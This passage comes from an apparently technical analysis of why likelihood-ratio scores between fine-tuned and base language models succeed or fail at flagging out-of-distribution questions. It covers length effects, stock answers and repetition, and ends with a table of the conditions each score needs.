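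For the law model, $S_q$ ranked SQuAD and BoolQ backwards, even though a loss on every token should have helped just as much, because court opinions are full of passages like those in CaseHOLD. Too little training is a possible reason. The published settings for the original models are 10,000 steps with 32 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, or at most 655 million tokens, including the general instructions. The legal collection has 16.7 billion. But the medical model had the same settings and did not fail.

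Passage length is a more plausible explanation. If conversation training lowered the log-probability of formal prose by 0.03 per token relative to the base model, a 200-token legal passage would score +6. A 12-token foreign question that lost 0.2 per token would score +2.4. The foreign question would correctly score higher per token, but the total scores would rank the pair backwards. PubMedQA's titles are short enough to avoid this problem.

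The training loss therefore explains much of the maths result, and brevity explains very little. The loss is probably not the main cause of the law result. A direct test of the maths explanation would be to fine-tune two copies of Llama 2 on the same maths problems, one with the loss on every token and one with the loss on the solutions only, and compare their question scores.

### Answers that reveal their subject

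The answer score $S_a$ works when the subject of a question can be identified from the answer alone. A legal holding has a recognisable form that advice about a kitchen task lacks. The equation for average log scores implies that legal holdings should have low scores, because the law model fits them better than the base model does, and that kitchen advice should have higher scores. This is close to the setting of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, because the two groups of answers come from different distributions.

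Length may also have contributed to the law model's good results. When an answer is scored alone, it appears at the start of a text, without the conversational format that a chat model was trained on, which could lower its probability under law-chat whatever its subject. If its log-probability fell by 0.1 per token, a foreign reply of 100 tokens would score +10 and a holding of 30 tokens would score +3. At a divergence of 0.2 per token, their conditional scores would be −20 and −6. The difference in length would then make $S_a$ look excellent and $S_{a\mid q}$ look terrible, as they do on PIQA, even if neither score depended on the subject.

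If length were the only cause, whichever of the other two foreign sets has the stronger reversal in $S_{a\mid q}$ should also have the higher AUROC with $S_a$. BoolQ has the stronger reversal, but its AUROC with $S_a$ is 0.888, compared with 0.908 for SQuAD. The gap is small, but the subject or style of the answers probably matters too. Per-token averages for both scores would show how much of the result depends on length.

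The main danger for $S_a$ is a model that answers everything in the same way. Yu and colleagues ended every training solution with a fixed phrase introducing the final result, so that a program could find the number. MetaMath's reply about nuclear power plants also ends with this phrase, which makes the reply look even more like the solution to a word problem.

This may be why $S_a$ was close to guessing on SQuAD and BoolQ when GSM8K was the in-distribution set. The same models reached AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.65 when MATH replaced GSM8K. GSM8K's solutions are simple arithmetic in plain English, and the reply about power plants looks the same. MATH's solutions to competition problems contain more formulas and are easier to tell apart from that reply. They may also be longer, so this comparison does not isolate style either.

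Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned models generally give such default answers. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. In that work, "unfamiliar" means beyond what the base model knows. A question about nuclear power plants is out-of-distribution for MetaMath but probably familiar to Llama 2, so applying the finding to it is an extrapolation. If the finding also holds for out-of-distribution questions like this one, their answers will often resemble in-domain answers, and $S_a$ will miss those cases.

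The same finding suggests labelling unfamiliar training examples with "I don't know", so that the model tends to give that reply to other unfamiliar questions. This makes the system safer but can make the score misleading. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "I don't know" as a text on its own from 0.0001 to 0.05. Its log score is then −6.2, which in a system with short answers may be lower than the score of a correct in-domain answer. The detector would then classify the question as familiar even though the model replied "I don't know". Searching the reply for that phrase would be more reliable.

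Stock answers affect the other scores differently. A fixed reply always gets the same $S_a$, as identical numerical answers do, but the conditional score can still vary because the base model may assign the reply a higher probability after some questions than after others. Output perplexity is low whenever the model assigns its stock reply a high probability, as may have happened with the summariser's copyright notice.

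The effect of repetition, as in MetaMath's reply, which repeats one sentence over and over, is harder to predict. Once a sentence has appeared a few times, both models assign almost equal probabilities to each further token of it, so the log ratio barely changes. If the first 20 tokens contribute −0.2 each and the next 80 contribute −0.01 each, the conditional log score is −4.8, while a worked solution of 100 tokens at −0.2 each scores −20. The higher score correctly makes the repeated answer look foreign.

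But a model that repeats itself may not stop until it reaches the system's length limit. If the fine-tuned model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.999 and the base model gives it 0.95, their log probabilities differ by about 0.05 per token. Over 1,000 tokens the log score falls by 50, and the question looks more familiar than any normal maths problem. Whether the detector catches such an answer can therefore depend on the length limit, which someone may have chosen without considering detection. Stopping the score at the first repeated sentence would avoid this.

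### Conditions for each score

The joint score is the sum of two parts and mostly follows whichever varies more, which was the question score for the law and medical models. When both parts rank the questions correctly, the sum can be better than either part alone. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this happened with MetaMath-7B when GSM8K was the in-distribution set and PIQA the foreign one.

A developer can check for some failures without any foreign questions. If held-out in-domain questions have a positive average $\log S_q$, the fine-tuned model fits them worse than the base model does, and the reason for using the question score no longer holds. If their conditional log scores are close to zero, foreign questions have little room to score higher, because sampled answers rarely have log scores far above zero. Plotting either score against length shows whether that score mainly measures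 length.

| Score | What must hold | Sign of failure | A case that shows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw likelihood | Foreign texts are about as long, and as predictable in themselves, as familiar ones | Short or formulaic foreign texts look familiar | Newsgroup posts against single sentences from film reviews |
| Output perplexity | The model is less certain of its output when the input is foreign | Foreign inputs get confident outputs | The BBC summariser on CNN/Daily Mail articles |
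| $S_q$ | Fine-tuning improved the fit to in-domain questions more than to foreign ones | In-domain log scores are positive and rise with the length of the question | MetaMath against SQuAD and BoolQ (length effect inferred) |
| $S_a$ | Answers to foreign questions differ from in-domain answers even without the question | Foreign answers share the in-domain format, or many answers are identical | MetaMath on GSM8K against SQuAD and BoolQ |
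| $S_{q,a}$ | Both parts rank correctly, or the part that does so varies more | The joint score follows a question score that ranks backwards | The law model against SQuAD and BoolQ |
| $S_{a\mid q}$ | Fine-tuning changed in-domain answers more than foreign ones, added up over all tokens | In-domain log scores are near zero, or scores fall steadily as answers get longer | The law model against PIQA (cause inferred) |
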